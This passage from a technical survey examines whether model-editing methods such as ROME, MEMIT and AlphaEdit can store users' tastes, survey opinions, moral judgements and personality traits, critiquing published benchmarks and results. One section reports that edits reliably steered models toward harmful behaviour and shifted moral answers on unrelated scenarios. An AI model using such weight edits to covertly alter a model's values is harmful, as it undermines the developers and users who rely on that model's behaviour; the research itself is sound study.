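Database researchers faced a similar problem earlier. Li, Feng and colleagues (2019) note in *Subjective Databases* that a tuple is either in the answer to a query or not, although many attributes people care about have no unambiguous value. *Monotonic and Nonmonotonic Preference Revision* defines a preference as a relation between two tuples, written t₁ ≻ t₂. If neither tuple is preferred, the two are indifferent.

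On that definition, a preference for Thai food over Italian compares two options. A developer could write each comparison as a fact, such as (Thai food, is liked by Alice more than, Italian food). Covering ten cuisines could take up to 45 such facts. Alice may also like Thai food more than several other cuisines, but the tuple has room for only one object. The model would also have to infer from "Thai over Italian" and "Italian over Mexican" that Alice prefers Thai to Mexican, and edited models are poor at such inferences.

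### Degree: a taste has a strength

Suppose Alice picks Thai food 60% of the time, Italian 30% and Mexican 10%. A developer who has to name one target object would choose "Thai". ROME's search would then push the probability of "Thai" towards 100%.

Cross-entropy measures how well a model's probabilities match Alice's choices. It is the average of −log q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the cuisine she actually picked, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For a model that predicts 98% Thai, 1% Italian and 1% Mexican, it is

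−0.6 log 0.98 − 0.3 log 0.01 − 0.1 log 0.01 ≈ 1.85 nats.

| Predicted Thai / Italian / Mexican, in percent | Cross-entropy, in nats |
|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 (perfect match) | 0.90 |
| 60 / 20 / 20 | 0.95 |
| 33 / 33 / 33 | 1.10 |
| 95 / 2.5 / 2.5 | 1.51 |
| 98 / 1 / 1 | 1.85 |

By this measure, the edited model predicts Alice's choices worse than a model that knows nothing about her and gives each cuisine a third.

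The overconfidence does no harm if the model only has to name her most likely choice. Always answering "Thai" is right 60% of the time, whereas answering in the proportions 60/30/10 would match her choice only 46% of the time. The strength of the preference matters when the model suggests dinner every week, or has to choose between a Thai restaurant and a closer one. The usual editing scores don't measure whether the model gets that strength right. Strict efficacy is perfect whether the model gives "Thai" a probability of 60% or 98%, and efficacy magnitude, the gap between the probabilities of the new and old answers, is higher for the more extreme model.

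Qiu, Hakso and colleagues (2026) make the same argument in *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing*. They write that maximising the likelihood of one answer suppresses other plausible answers, and that an edit that generalises spreads this error to related questions.

Editing can push the probability of a new fact far above that of facts the model already knew. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*. In the unedited models, known facts averaged 0.39 in GPT-2 XL, 0.52 in Llama 2 7B and 0.49 in Llama 3 8B. After edits with EMMET, the batch version of ROME, the new facts averaged 0.98, 0.92 and 0.99.

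The probabilities are extreme because the search runs so long. When Gupta and colleagues stopped it as soon as the target was the most probable token in every training context, the averages fell to 0.47, 0.59 and 0.61. This also shortened each edit by 39% to 76%, depending on the method and model. But this rule doesn't let a developer choose the final probability, which was only 0.14 for new facts edited with MEMIT on GPT-2 XL.

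Editing datasets add to the problem by favouring questions with one answer. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) keeps relations such as "capital of" but drops "has child", because a model could name a different child and still be right. This rule makes sense for detecting factual errors, but it would exclude most tastes.

Some work does allow several objects. In RippleEdits, Cohen and colleagues treat an edit to a relation such as "sibling" or "occupation" as adding an object to a set. *Neighboring Perturbations of Knowledge Editing on Large Language Models* (2024) also adds a new object to a set of correct answers, then tests the model on the original answers and on sampled false ones.

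Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) show in *SetKE* that current editors mishandle facts with several correct answers. For example, the Roman Empire lay in both Europe and Asia, but an edit that changes "Europe" to "Africa" may turn both answers into "Africa". The paper tests MEND, ROME and MEMIT on 500 CounterFact facts that share an element, such as the subject and relation, with other facts, and on 500 that don't. The editors generally did worse on the overlapping facts. The paper's proposed method, also called SetKE, edits the whole set of answers at once, here from {Europe, Asia} to {Africa, Asia}.

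A set of objects still doesn't record how strongly a person prefers each one. If several objects are alternatives for the same place in an answer and the loss gives each the same weight, the loss is lowest when they are equally probable. Alice's three objects would each get a probability of one third.

A better reply to the argument from degree is to replace the single target object with a target distribution. The first term of ROME's score would become

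−(1/N) Σⱼ Σₖ pₖ log P_z[oₖ | xⱼ + p],

where oₖ is the *k*-th answer and pₖ is its intended share. This sum is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the intended ones, and the matrix update stays the same because it stores whatever value vector the search finds. ROME's early-stopping rule would need changing, however. It ends the search when the score falls to 0.05, and here the score can't fall below 0.90.

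Qiu and colleagues use such a distribution, and note that ordinary editing is the special case where one answer has probability 1. They tested it on ProtoQA, a set of commonsense questions that drew different answers from many people, using each answer's share of the votes as the target. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B after edits to 8,326 questions it had answered wrongly. A score of 1 means that the model's probabilities match the votes exactly. The unedited model scored 0.04.

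| Editor | Trained on the most popular answer | Trained on the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| GRACE | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| SoftEdit | – | 0.95 |

Fine-tuning and GRACE improved greatly when only the target changed, which supports the view that the objective causes much of the problem. AlphaEdit, the only locate-then-edit method tested, barely improved. But after thousands of edits to shared weights, it also failed to give any accepted answer to about a third of the questions, so its result is weak evidence about whether one careful edit could encode a distribution. Qiu and colleagues' own method, SoftEdit, stores a separate weight change for each edit and applies it only to similar questions.

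SoftEdit can also convert a ranking without percentages into an approximate distribution. This suits people who can rank their preferences but can't say how much they prefer one option to another.

The KLOD loss by Jeong and colleagues, which stops at a chosen probability, is a partial alternative. With a threshold of 60%, the probability of Thai food for Alice could end up near the right level, and the split between Italian and Mexican would stay as it was in the unedited model. The threshold applies to each token, so a two-token answer could end up at 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. KLOD is also a fine-tuning method, so it is evidence of what a different objective can do rather than of what ROME can do.

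Both replies depend on having the right percentages. The votes in ProtoQA come from a crowd, and one person's habits are harder to measure. If Alice chooses Thai food 60% of the time in the long run, the share observed over ten meals will typically be off by about 15 percentage points.

It is also unclear what a preference's strength should change in the model. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) point out that a language model can express uncertainty through its next-token probabilities or in words, and that an editor has to choose between them. A developer could store "usually Thai, sometimes Italian" as the target object without changing ROME, but the model would then have to act on that phrase when it makes a suggestion.

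### Context: the occasion often comes after the subject

Alice may want Thai food with friends and Italian food with her grandparents. ROME's key can't reflect words that come after the subject, so the key is the same for "What should Alice eat with her friends?" and "What should Alice eat with her grandparents?", and the edited module returns the same vector for both.

If the occasion comes first, as in "With her grandparents, Alice should eat", the key can reflect it. But ROME uses random prefixes to help the edit work after any text, which makes it harder for the edit to depend on the occasion. The edit also always lies along Λ, whatever the key, so the words before "Alice" can strengthen, weaken or even reverse the push towards Thai food, but they can't turn it into a push towards Italian food.

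A second edit with its own key for the grandparents would add another direction. But the two keys would probably be very similar, and storing different values under nearly identical keys requires large changes to the weights. These conclusions follow from the equations, not from an experiment with preferences.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues describe a related problem of missing context. An edit request usually consists of one input and one output, without the conversation or source that would help to interpret it. *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes personality as more complex and context-dependent than factual knowledge.

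Even so, attention in later layers can combine the vector that the edit adds at "Alice" with the words about friends or grandparents. A developer could search for one value vector that produces "Thai" after the first question and "Italian" after the second. MEMIT-Merge already does something similar for several relations of one subject, and by the same reasoning it could handle occasions. However, edits to several facts about one subject may disturb one another (*Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, 2025).

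Later layers don't reliably correct an edit trained on a single prompt. In the overfitting tests by Zhang and colleagues, edited models favoured the target object even on other questions about the subject, and *REACT* (2025) describes the same bias. If Alice's edit had this bias, the model might answer "Thai food" when asked what music she likes.

Hwang and colleagues use a different workaround and put the context before the subject. To make a model favour logic over emotion, they start the prompt by asking whether it finds emotional or factual arguments more persuasive, then begin the answer with "I usually feel more persuaded by". The subject is "I", the target is "factual", and they make the edit with r-ROME, a corrected version of ROME. The key at "I" can therefore carry information about the question, but it may also differ from the key at "I" in other conversations. They use 12 such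 prompts for each trait because personality, unlike a single fact, shows up in many ways.

### Subject: one taste covers many subjects

Huang and colleagues also converted PrefEval, a benchmark for remembering preferences in long conversations, into a form that model editors can use. In one record, a user with a severe peanut allergy is about to visit Thailand and asks for authentic Thai restaurants. The question is difficult because Thai cooking often uses peanuts. They represented the allergy as the subject "restaurants" and the target "peanut-free".

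This conversion leaves out much of what the user said:

- **Other foods.** The allergy also applies to street stalls, airline snacks and birthday cakes. By ROME's equations, these have their own keys, so an edit to "restaurants" needn't reach them.
- **The answer itself.** The user wants the names of restaurants, and "peanut-free" is a property. The model still has to work out which restaurants have it.
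- **The prohibition.** ROME makes one named answer more probable, whereas an allergy rules out many answers. Some of them, such as pad thai, contain peanuts without mentioning them in their names.
- **The severity.** Nothing in the new tuple distinguishes a dangerous allergy from a mild dislike.

Even within one topic, rewording the subject changes the key. Huang and colleagues therefore edit a cluster of similar subjects instead of one. For a user who likes cycling, the cluster contains "hobby", "pastime", "interest", "leisure activity" and five other terms, and the targets include "cycling", "biking" and "bicycling". The researchers generated the synonyms with another language model and checked them by hand.

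The best answer to the problem is therefore to make several edits that cover several subjects, which works when a developer can list the subjects in advance. But "What should I do this weekend?" contains none of the nine terms for a hobby, so ROME's equations alone would predict little improvement on it. Yet Huang and colleagues report that larger clusters also helped with such indirect questions. The keys may have more in common than the words do, or the gain may come from editors, such as fine-tuning, that don't depend on a single key.

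A broader subject would avoid a long list. Many of a user's questions contain the word "I", for example, and an edit to it could reach most of them. But the key contains no information about the words that follow, so the edit would also affect questions unrelated to the taste. The choice of subject is therefore a compromise between missing relevant questions and changing irrelevant ones.

### User: the tuple leaves out who is asking

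Huang and colleagues say that the user and the relation stay constant in their edits while the response changes. This works when each model serves one person. In a shared model, an edit that links "restaurants" to "peanut-free" affects everyone who asks about restaurants, including people who want dishes with peanuts.

Two users with different tastes need conflicting edits. Suppose Alice and Bob both want the model to complete "My favourite cuisine is", Alice with "Thai" and Bob with "Italian". The prompt is the same, so it produces the same key, and a matrix can return only one value per key. If the developer runs ROME twice, the second edit completely replaces the first.

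MEMIT's formula would blend two users' conflicting edits. In the two-input memory from the ROME section, suppose Alice's edit requires the output (3, 1) for the key (1, 1) and Bob's requires (1, 3) for the same key. With the same W and C, MEMIT's update makes the matrix return (1.71, 1.71) for that key, which is neither user's answer.

*OneEdit* (2024) includes a test in which two or three users in turn edit the same fact in a shared model. With two users, ROME scored 0.987 on efficacy and 0.040 on specificity in GPT-J. The reported measures don't cover whether each user gets their own answer back. That makes sense for facts, since at least one of two people who disagree about a capital city is wrong, but two people can have different preferences about dinner without either being wrong.

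Putting the user's name in the subject, as in (Alice, favourite cuisine, Thai), avoids the conflict when someone asks about Alice by name. But when Alice types "What should I eat?", the prompt doesn't contain her name. A developer could add it at the start of the conversation, and the lower layers might then carry it into the key for "I". The equations don't determine whether her key would differ enough from Bob's to hold a different answer, so that question remains open.

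The pronoun "I" is also ambiguous. In the edits by Hwang and colleagues it stands for the model, whereas in Alice's message it stands for Alice. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues raise a broader version of this problem. A language model may have one set of beliefs, or it may express the beliefs of different characters depending on the context, in which case it is unclear whose beliefs an edit changes.

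Storing each user's weight changes separately solves the problem more cleanly, and ROME's changes are small. One edit consists of two vectors, Λ and C⁻¹k*. In GPT-2 XL, these have 1,600 and 6,400 entries, so each stored preference takes 8,000 numbers, compared with the model's 1.5 billion weights. A server could keep the vectors in Alice's account and add their product to the matrix only while it answers her. SoftEdit already adds stored weight changes temporarily, but it selects them by the question, not the user.

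With this arrangement, the account system identifies the user before the model runs, so the software around the model has to pick the right edit. The tuple still doesn't identify the user.

### Scope: where does a preference stop applying?

For CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, Meng and colleagues could look up nearby subjects in Wikidata, because the correct answers were on record.

No record specifies when Alice's love of hiking should matter. It should affect plans for her free weekend, and perhaps a holiday with friends, but probably not a weekend for her elderly parents or a present for her nephew. If she breaks her ankle, it should stop affecting her plans for a while. The scope of a factual edit can also be unclear, but people then disagree about what would be true if the fact changed. The scope of a preference is ultimately up to the user, who may not have thought about it.

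Huang and colleagues define a function I(s, r) that turns a subject and relation into a set of relevant questions, and they require the model to answer every other question as before. Their definition leaves the hard part, choosing the set, unsolved. Each question is also either in the set or outside it, whereas a preference for hiking may matter a great deal for one trip and only slightly for another.

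Qiu and colleagues found that closely related questions can have very different distributions of answers, so similar wording is not a reliable guide either. They tested whether an edited model reflects these differences, with 1 again as a perfect score. On ProtoQA in Llama 3.1 8B, the unedited model scored 0.07, GRACE with a target distribution scored 0.17, and SoftEdit scored 0.47. On rewordings, which should share the edited distribution, SoftEdit scored 0.72. It therefore generalises better than it recognises exceptions, even though it uses another language model to check whether a new question paraphrases the edited one.

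To preserve the subject's meaning, ROME penalizes changes in how the model continues "{subject} is a". This safeguard suits preferences poorly. The prompt reads naturally for the Space Needle, but it becomes "restaurants is a" for the peanut allergy and "I is a" for an edit about the speaker, so it is doubtful how much of the subject's meaning the penalty protects in these cases.

The most promising reply is to define the scope with examples. *SAKE* (2025) represents an edit as a set of prompts it should apply to, and a detector checks whether a new input belongs to that set. When there are few edits, an expert can write the prompts and specify the desired behaviour in detail. Alice could similarly mark some questions as relevant to hiking and others as irrelevant.

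*Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (2024) counts an example as learned when its loss falls below a threshold, because ordinary language has no single correct continuation. It also limits how much the model's overall loss may rise, instead of testing a neighbourhood set of unrelated questions. This restricts the total damage, but it can't show whether Alice wanted a particular change.

### Which limits come from the key-value form?

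The difficulty of encoding **degree** of preference comes mainly from the editing objective. ROME's update can store any value vector, including one that produces a 60/30/10 split, if such a vector exists and the optimization targets that split. The data must also include the proportions, which the standard tuple datasets don't.

**Scope** is limited mainly by the data, because no editing formula can keep a change within a boundary that the data doesn't describe. Better examples would help any editor, but ROME could make only partial use of them. If a relevant and an irrelevant question have the same key, the edited matrix gives both the same output, and only later layers can separate them.

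**Context** and **subject** come closest to being limits of the key-value form. A key returns the same value whatever words follow it, and an edit has little effect on subjects whose keys are unlike the edited one. A better search can let later layers take the occasion into account, and more edits can cover more subjects, but the developer has to foresee those occasions and subjects.

The **user** limit applies beyond ROME. Any model that uses the same weights for everyone gives the same probabilities for the same input, so fine-tuning can't make it treat Alice and Bob differently either unless the input identifies them. ROME has a second difficulty, because even when the input identifies them, their keys may be too similar for it to store different answers.

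## What happened when researchers edited tastes, opinions, morals and personality?

The arguments about degree, context, subject, user and scope rest mostly on ROME's equations, which don't show how much each limit matters in practice. Several groups have edited tastes, survey opinions, moral judgements and personality traits into language models and measured the results. They used different editors, so if ROME failed in a study, that doesn't always mean editing as a whole failed.

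### Tastes

Huang, Cui and colleagues used their UPQA questions to compare ROME with GRACE, LoRA, two forms of fine-tuning and a plain prompt. The prompt puts the user's preference in front of the question, while the editing methods write it into the weights instead. The tests covered six open models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

ROME did very well on direct questions, such as "What's my hobby?", but failed on rewordings, indirect questions and requests for product recommendations. For the user who likes cycling, the reworded question is "What do I enjoy doing in my free time?" ROME's key has little to match there because the word "hobby" is missing. FT-M, a form of fine-tuning that computes its loss only on the answer, was competitive on these harder questions. Prompting retained some accuracy on rewordings but was far less accurate than the editors overall, which is surprising because the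 prompt already contains the preference.

Scores on both reworded and indirect questions rose with the size of the synonym cluster, and most of the gain came by a cluster size of three. Even with a single subject, the edited models answered indirect questions better than the prompted ones.

The indirect questions are easier than they look, however. Huang, Cui and colleagues had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, write them and told it to guide the conversation towards the target answer. For the cyclist, it wrote "What's a good way to stay active and get around town?" Many models would suggest a bicycle without knowing anything about the user.

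The strongest result for editing comes from long conversations. The researchers took preferences from PrefEval, such as the severe peanut allergy, and inserted up to ten turns of unrelated chat before the test question. The prompted model, which read the preference only once at the start, acknowledged it in fewer than 20% of its answers by the eighth turn, while the edited models still did so at a high rate after ten turns. An edit has no position in the conversation, so added text doesn't move it further from the question.

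This test favours the edits in two ways. A developer who relies on prompts could repeat the preference before every question, which would remove most of the distance between the two. The judge, again Claude Sonnet 4, also accepted any sign that the model was aware of the preference, so an answer that mentions the allergy and then recommends a risky restaurant would pass.

The edits were quick and did little measurable harm. ROME took about 2.0 seconds per edit, LoRA 13.6, and FT-M, a kind of fine-tuning, only 0.2. After ROME edits, Llama 3 8B's score on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 62.00% to 61.53%, and OLMo 2 7B's fell from 58.40% to 57.27%. These are averages over five edits and don't show what editing in a long list of preferences would do.

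The UPQA dataset limits what the study can show about tastes. Its users are based on synthetic personas, and many of their "preferences" are facts with one right answer, such as having a dog or working as a teacher. The scoring mainly checks whether the answer contains the target word, with the language model as a fallback judge, and no people rated the answers. Huang, Cui and colleagues left out a baseline that retrieves the user's preferences from a store because they considered the dataset too small for retrieval to be meaningful. They concede that prompting is easier to deploy and may already work well in short conversations.

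### Opinions

In *PERSONAEDIT*, Huang, Chen and Yen (2026) chose 30 respondents from OpinionQA, a dataset built from Pew Research surveys of Americans. The sample was limited to people who had taken part in all 15 survey waves, and included ten whose answers the unedited Llama 3.1 8B predicted well, ten whose answers it predicted badly and ten in between.

Each survey answer became a fact tuple. For a question about how much the respondent worries about "being the victim of a terrorist attack", the subject is "victim of a terrorist attack", the relation is the rest of the question, and the target object is the respondent's answer, "Worry a little". Because the subject comes last, ROME-style keys can encode the whole question.

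For each respondent, the method selects 200 of 300 answers and edits them into a separate copy of the model. To cover the person's views with fewer edits, it compares the answers by their hidden states at the subject's last token, in the layer that the editor changes. It sorts the 300 states into 18 groups and picks the answers nearest the centre of each group, taking more from larger groups. The edited model is then tested on how well it predicts that person's answers to other questions, more than 700 for most respondents.

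The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. The prompts contained the respondent's three most relevant earlier answers, a demographic description, or both. GPT-5.4 is a larger closed model that received the same prompts but was not edited.

| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, unedited | Llama 3.1 8B, edited | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.38 | 44.67 | 37.63 |
| Three earlier answers | 43.00 | 45.73 | 48.39 |
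| Demographic description | 41.44 | 45.35 | 49.67 |
| Both | 44.60 | 47.00 | 51.51 |

Editing alone improved the predictions for all 30 respondents and did about as well as the best prompt on the same model (44.67% versus 44.60% accuracy, p = 0.94). Adding the full prompt to the edited model raised accuracy to 47.00%, significantly higher than with the prompt alone (p = 0.0001), so the edits and the prompt supply partly different information. A stronger model with the full prompt still did best, at 51.51%.

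The edited model gave the respondent's answer to about 88% of the 200 questions it had been edited on, but to fewer than half of the others. The number of edits mattered more than how the method chose them. Accuracy on unseen questions was 38.23% with 20 edits, 42.63% with 120 and 44.67% with 200. With 20 edits, random selection reached 37.56%, less than a percentage point below the clustering method.

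### Does one opinion carry over to another?

Huang, Chen and Yen separately tested how editing an opinion affects related ones. For ten respondents, they edited 120 answers from the survey topic with the most questions, then tested the remaining questions on that topic and questions on other topics. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Questions tested | Average change | Respondents better off | Worse off | Unchanged |
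|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited questions | +49.58 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Unseen, same topic | +1.60 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Unseen, other topics | +3.54 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Editing a person's views on one topic therefore did almost nothing, on average, for their other views on it. Individual results ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 22.6, which suggests that few questions were left to test. The figures for each respondent in the paper's appendix are worse, averaging a loss of about half a point on the same topic, with five of the ten respondents worse off, and a gain of 2.3 points on other topics. The two sets of figures don't match, but neither shows a reliable gain within a topic.

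The researchers conclude that topics labelled by people predict poorly where an edit spreads, and that similarity between hidden states predicts it better. The wider gains may also come from the edits teaching the model how to answer a survey. The scoring looks for the text of an option in the model's output, and Huang, Chen and Yen saw models of this size drift into long free-form answers when they tested a rival method. An edited model may only have learned to reply in the options' wording, or to prefer the options that most people choose.

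The gains were similar across groups, which is consistent with this. Accuracy rose by 12.1 points for the respondents whom the unedited model predicted worst, 11.3 for the middle group and 10.5 for those it predicted best. If most of the benefit came from learning an individual's views, the gains might differ more between people. Editing a model with one respondent's answers and testing it on another's would show how much of the benefit is specific to the individual, but the paper reports no such control.

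Editing tended to help more for respondents with more consistent answers, measured by how similar a person's answers were within each group of questions. The rank correlation between consistency and improvement was 0.42 on the questions used for editing (p = 0.02) and 0.30 on unseen questions, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). This fits the idea that a few edits can represent a person's other views only if those views agree with one another.

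The choice of editor had a large effect. The next table shows how often the edited model gave the respondent's answer to the original question and to a rewording of it.

| Editor | Llama 3.1 8B, original | Llama 3.1 8B, reworded | GPT-J, original | GPT-J, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 39.65 | 41.02 | 27.18 | 23.92 |
| ROME | 39.28 | 40.83 | 28.32 | 23.68 |
| MEMIT | 89.67 | 64.68 | 95.75 | 47.30 |
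| AlphaEdit | 89.47 | 66.33 | 97.35 | 47.83 |

ROME appears to have stored none of the opinions, and it left the models' scores on general language tests unchanged. Other researchers have seen ROME ruin models within a few dozen sequential edits, so it probably wasn't working as intended here, and we can conclude little about ROME from this result. MEMIT and AlphaEdit stored about 90% or more of the opinions, but a good part of them were lost when the question was reworded.

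The method is also slow. Editing 200 answers takes about two hours on an NVIDIA H100, a processor built for AI work, and AlphaEdit needs a further one-time calculation of about 25 hours. Huang, Chen and Yen point out that a test based on 30 people's multiple-choice answers about social and political topics doesn't represent open conversation or opinions that change.

### Morals

A moral judgement fits into a fact tuple more easily than a taste does. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) represents it as an action, a verb phrase and a judgement. For example, "Confessing to a mistake" demonstrates "accountability", and the edit changes the judgement to "self-incrimination". Ripa and Davies used GPT-4 to generate more than 1,200 such edits across four schools of ethics: deontology (which judges actions by rules), utilitarianism (which judges them by their consequences), virtue ethics and care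 ethics.

Most edits replace a conventional judgement with an unusual one. The researchers reasoned that a method able to do this should also be able to make the milder corrections a developer would want. The main tests used five methods on GPT-2 XL. One of them, IKE (in-context knowledge editing), puts examples of the edit in the prompt and does not change the weights.

Each test reworded either the action or the verb phrase. For example, if an edit changes what "cheating" demonstrates from "dishonesty" to "resourcefulness", one test replaces "demonstrates" with "showcases", and another replaces "cheating" with "bending the rules during an exam". The scores are averages over the four schools, and a perfect score is 1.

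| Editor | Original wording | Relation reworded | Action reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, one layer | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

ROME's score depended on whether the relation or the action was reworded. The action is the subject of the edit, so a reworded action produces a different key, and Ripa and Davies give the same explanation. MEMIT had the same weakness when they wrote all 300 edits for one school into the model together. It scored 0.80 on reworded relations and 0.26 on reworded actions. ROME handled reworded actions better in a larger model. In a smaller test with 30 general actions per school, it scored 0.47 in Llama 2 7B and 0.30 in GPT-2 XL.

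LoRA had the best scores on both kinds of rewording, and Ripa and Davies suggest that this could mean moral reasoning is spread more widely over the weights than factual knowledge. The results don't require that explanation, because ROME also fails on facts when a prompt uses a synonym for the subject, and SERAC and IKE, which don't edit the base model's weights, handled reworded actions about as well as LoRA.

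The benchmark doesn't measure side effects well. The researchers first checked whether answers about other actions stayed the same, but every method got the same score. They then measured the average change in a probability, which was at most 0.003 for any method. A probability that stays close to zero can't change much, so the small numbers don't prove that the edits stayed local. Ripa and Davies call their test of locality limited.

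The researchers also checked whether GPT-2 XL held the conventional judgements before editing, by comparing the probabilities it gave to the old and new judgements. The gap was clear for utilitarianism, small for deontology, and close to zero for care ethics and virtue ethics. For those last two schools, an edit often had no firm judgement to overturn. The old and new judgements can also both be true, unlike the claims that a tower is in Seattle and that it is in Paris. Keeping a promise, for example, may show both reliability and rigidity.

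In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) made two kinds of edit. In one, the subject is a scenario and the object is the behaviour the model chooses. In the other, the subject is a behaviour and the object is the model's verdict on it. Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, has three tiers. The lowest tests whether a model can identify the moral side of an everyday situation, the middle one asks for judgements in clear cases, and the highest consists of ambiguous dilemmas. The researchers tested ROME, FT-M and a prompt-based editor on it, and ran further experiments with MEMIT, LoRA and GRACE.

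They report that editing reliably steered models towards either kind or harmful behaviour in the chosen scenarios on all three tiers. The "agents" in this study answer questions about scenarios, so the edits changed the choices they described rather than actions in the world.

The researchers also found that edits shifted a model's moral answers in scenarios that the edits didn't mention. They measured this as "moral accuracy", the share of correct answers over a wide range of scenarios. Some moral dimensions were more sensitive than others. The researchers present the spread as both a strength of the method and a danger. It conflicts with their goal that an edit should leave the model's behaviour on all other inputs unchanged. A wide effect is useful for changing a model's character, but it is a failure of specificity when the aim is to store one user's view on one matter.

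### Personality

*Editing Personality For Large Language Models* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the earliest of these studies, showed that an edit can look successful even when the model can't use it. Its benchmark, PersonalityEdit, contains 2,000 topics, each with opinions that GPT-4 wrote to express one of three traits: extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism. An edit names a topic and a trait, such as the band Coldplay and neuroticism. The edited model should then give a neurotic opinion of Coldplay, such as feeling overwhelmed by the hype, and keep its opinions on other topics.

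Such an edit targets a way of talking about a topic, which many different sentences can express. Mao and colleagues therefore used two kinds of score. Edit success is based on the likelihood of opinions that GPT-4 wrote, while trait accuracy comes from running a classifier on the opinion the edited model writes. Drawdown measures the damage on other topics, so lower is better. The table shows the results for the chat version of Llama 2 7B.

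| Method | Edit success | Drawdown | Trait accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 48.61 | 0.79 | 29.82 |
| SERAC | 51.74 | 0.22 | No fluent text |
| Prompt | 35.33 | 23.83 | 68.50 |
| IKE | 45.75 | 14.11 | 72.00 |

SERAC had the highest edit success and the least drawdown but couldn't write a fluent opinion. MEND's text showed the right trait in 29.82% of cases, no better than guessing among three traits, even after the researchers had removed incoherent passages. The two prompt-based methods did far better on the text but caused more change on other topics. Mao and colleagues didn't test ROME or MEMIT, so their results concern trained editors.

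PALETTE, Hwang and colleagues' method for editing the model's answers about itself, needs no training data. They worked mainly with the Myers-Briggs scheme, which describes people by four pairs of opposites such as thinking and feeling. They turned questions from a Myers-Briggs test into 12 edits for each trait. One edit makes the model say that "numbers" speak louder to it than people's stories.

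The edited model then replied to people describing their day or their troubles, and GPT-4o estimated the percentage split between the traits in its replies. The unedited Qwen 2.5 1.5B showed 36.5% thinking and 63.5% feeling. Twelve edits raised thinking to 62.0%, while a prompt asking for a thinking personality lowered it to 30.5%. The effect of the edits carried over from questionnaire answers to free conversation, a result that a narrow reading of ROME's equations would not suggest.

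The next table shows the scores averaged over all eight traits. The researchers trained QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA, on 10,000 to 23,000 examples per pair of traits.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 49.6 | 50.0 |
| PALETTE with MEMIT | 51.4 | 52.0 |
| PALETTE with r-ROME | 61.2 | 55.4 |
| QLoRA | 65.1 | 55.8 |
| Prompt | 60.2 | 72.1 |
| Prompt and PALETTE with r-ROME | 70.8 | 75.4 |

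On the small Qwen model, 12 edits did about as well as a prompt and came within a few points of QLoRA. The edits took 27 seconds, while QLoRA took more than ten minutes. For all eight traits, editing in the 12 questions and answers helped more than putting them in the prompt as examples. On Mistral, the prompt alone beat the edits alone on every trait, by about 17 points on average. In both models, combining the edits with the prompt worked better than the prompt alone for all eight traits, although the gain on Mistral was modest.

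The edits also made the model harder to push the other way with a prompt, but Hwang and colleagues measure this with a score that is highest when the model stays near neutral, not when it keeps the personality it was given. The score is 1/|p − 0.5|, where p is the share of a trait that the model shows when a prompt asks for the opposite. A model edited towards thinking that still showed 80% thinking under a feeling prompt would score 3.3, while one that fell to 55% would score 20, although it had lost most of the trait.

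*Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models* (2025) directly tests a similar conflict by prompting a model to show one trait and editing it to show another. With every editing method, success varied widely across the six conversions between neuroticism, agreeableness and extraversion, so some traits seem harder to override than others.

Edits for one trait, "perceiving" (the spontaneous and unstructured side of the scheme), lowered quality. On Qwen, naturalness fell from 4.08 to 3.64 on a five-point scale, and coherence from 4.06 to 3.78. Hwang and colleagues say that Mistral shows the same decline, but their Mistral table repeats the Qwen figures exactly, so it can't be used to confirm this.

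### Why r-ROME beat MEMIT on personality

MEMIT was weaker than r-ROME on every trait in both models. For "thinking" in Qwen, it reached 45.0%, compared with 62.0% for r-ROME. Hwang and colleagues attribute this to r-ROME generalising more flexibly. They argue that MEMIT makes a model repeat the same fact across contexts, which suits facts, whereas personality is expressed in varied sentences that share a meaning.

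Another explanation is that MEMIT compromises between different targets when their keys are similar, which may be the case here because most of the 12 edits share the subject "I". r-ROME instead writes each edit in full, one after another. Hwang and colleagues also adjusted r-ROME's settings for this task, which may have helped it.

The opinion study found the opposite ranking, with MEMIT storing most answers and ROME none. This doesn't refute either explanation, because that study wrote up to 200 answers about different subjects, whereas PALETTE writes 12 about one pronoun. So few edits leave r-ROME little opportunity to damage the model.

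### Which predictions held?

The prediction about subjects held up best, but the limit came from ROME's key rather than from the tuple. ROME and MEMIT failed when a question left out the words used as the subject. LoRA, trained on the same tuples in CounterMoral, still scored 0.86 when the action was reworded. The tuple therefore contains enough information for this kind of generalisation, but whether the model uses it depends on the editor.

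Results are mixed on whether edits can capture the degree of a preference. AlphaEdit and MEMIT stored survey answers that express strength in words, such as "Worry a little", about as reliably as facts. So a preference with a degree can still fit in the object's place if the scale has labels.

Predicting the strength of other opinions worked less well. For questions whose options form a scale, Huang, Chen and Yen measured how many steps each prediction was from the real answer. They averaged this distance separately for each option, so rare answers counted as much as common ones.

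| Method on Llama 3.1 8B | Exact answers, % | Average distance, steps |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 35.48 | 1.0728 |
| Three earlier answers in the prompt | 41.47 | 1.0842 |
| Full prompt | 42.50 | 1.1067 |
| Edited | 43.00 | 1.0669 |

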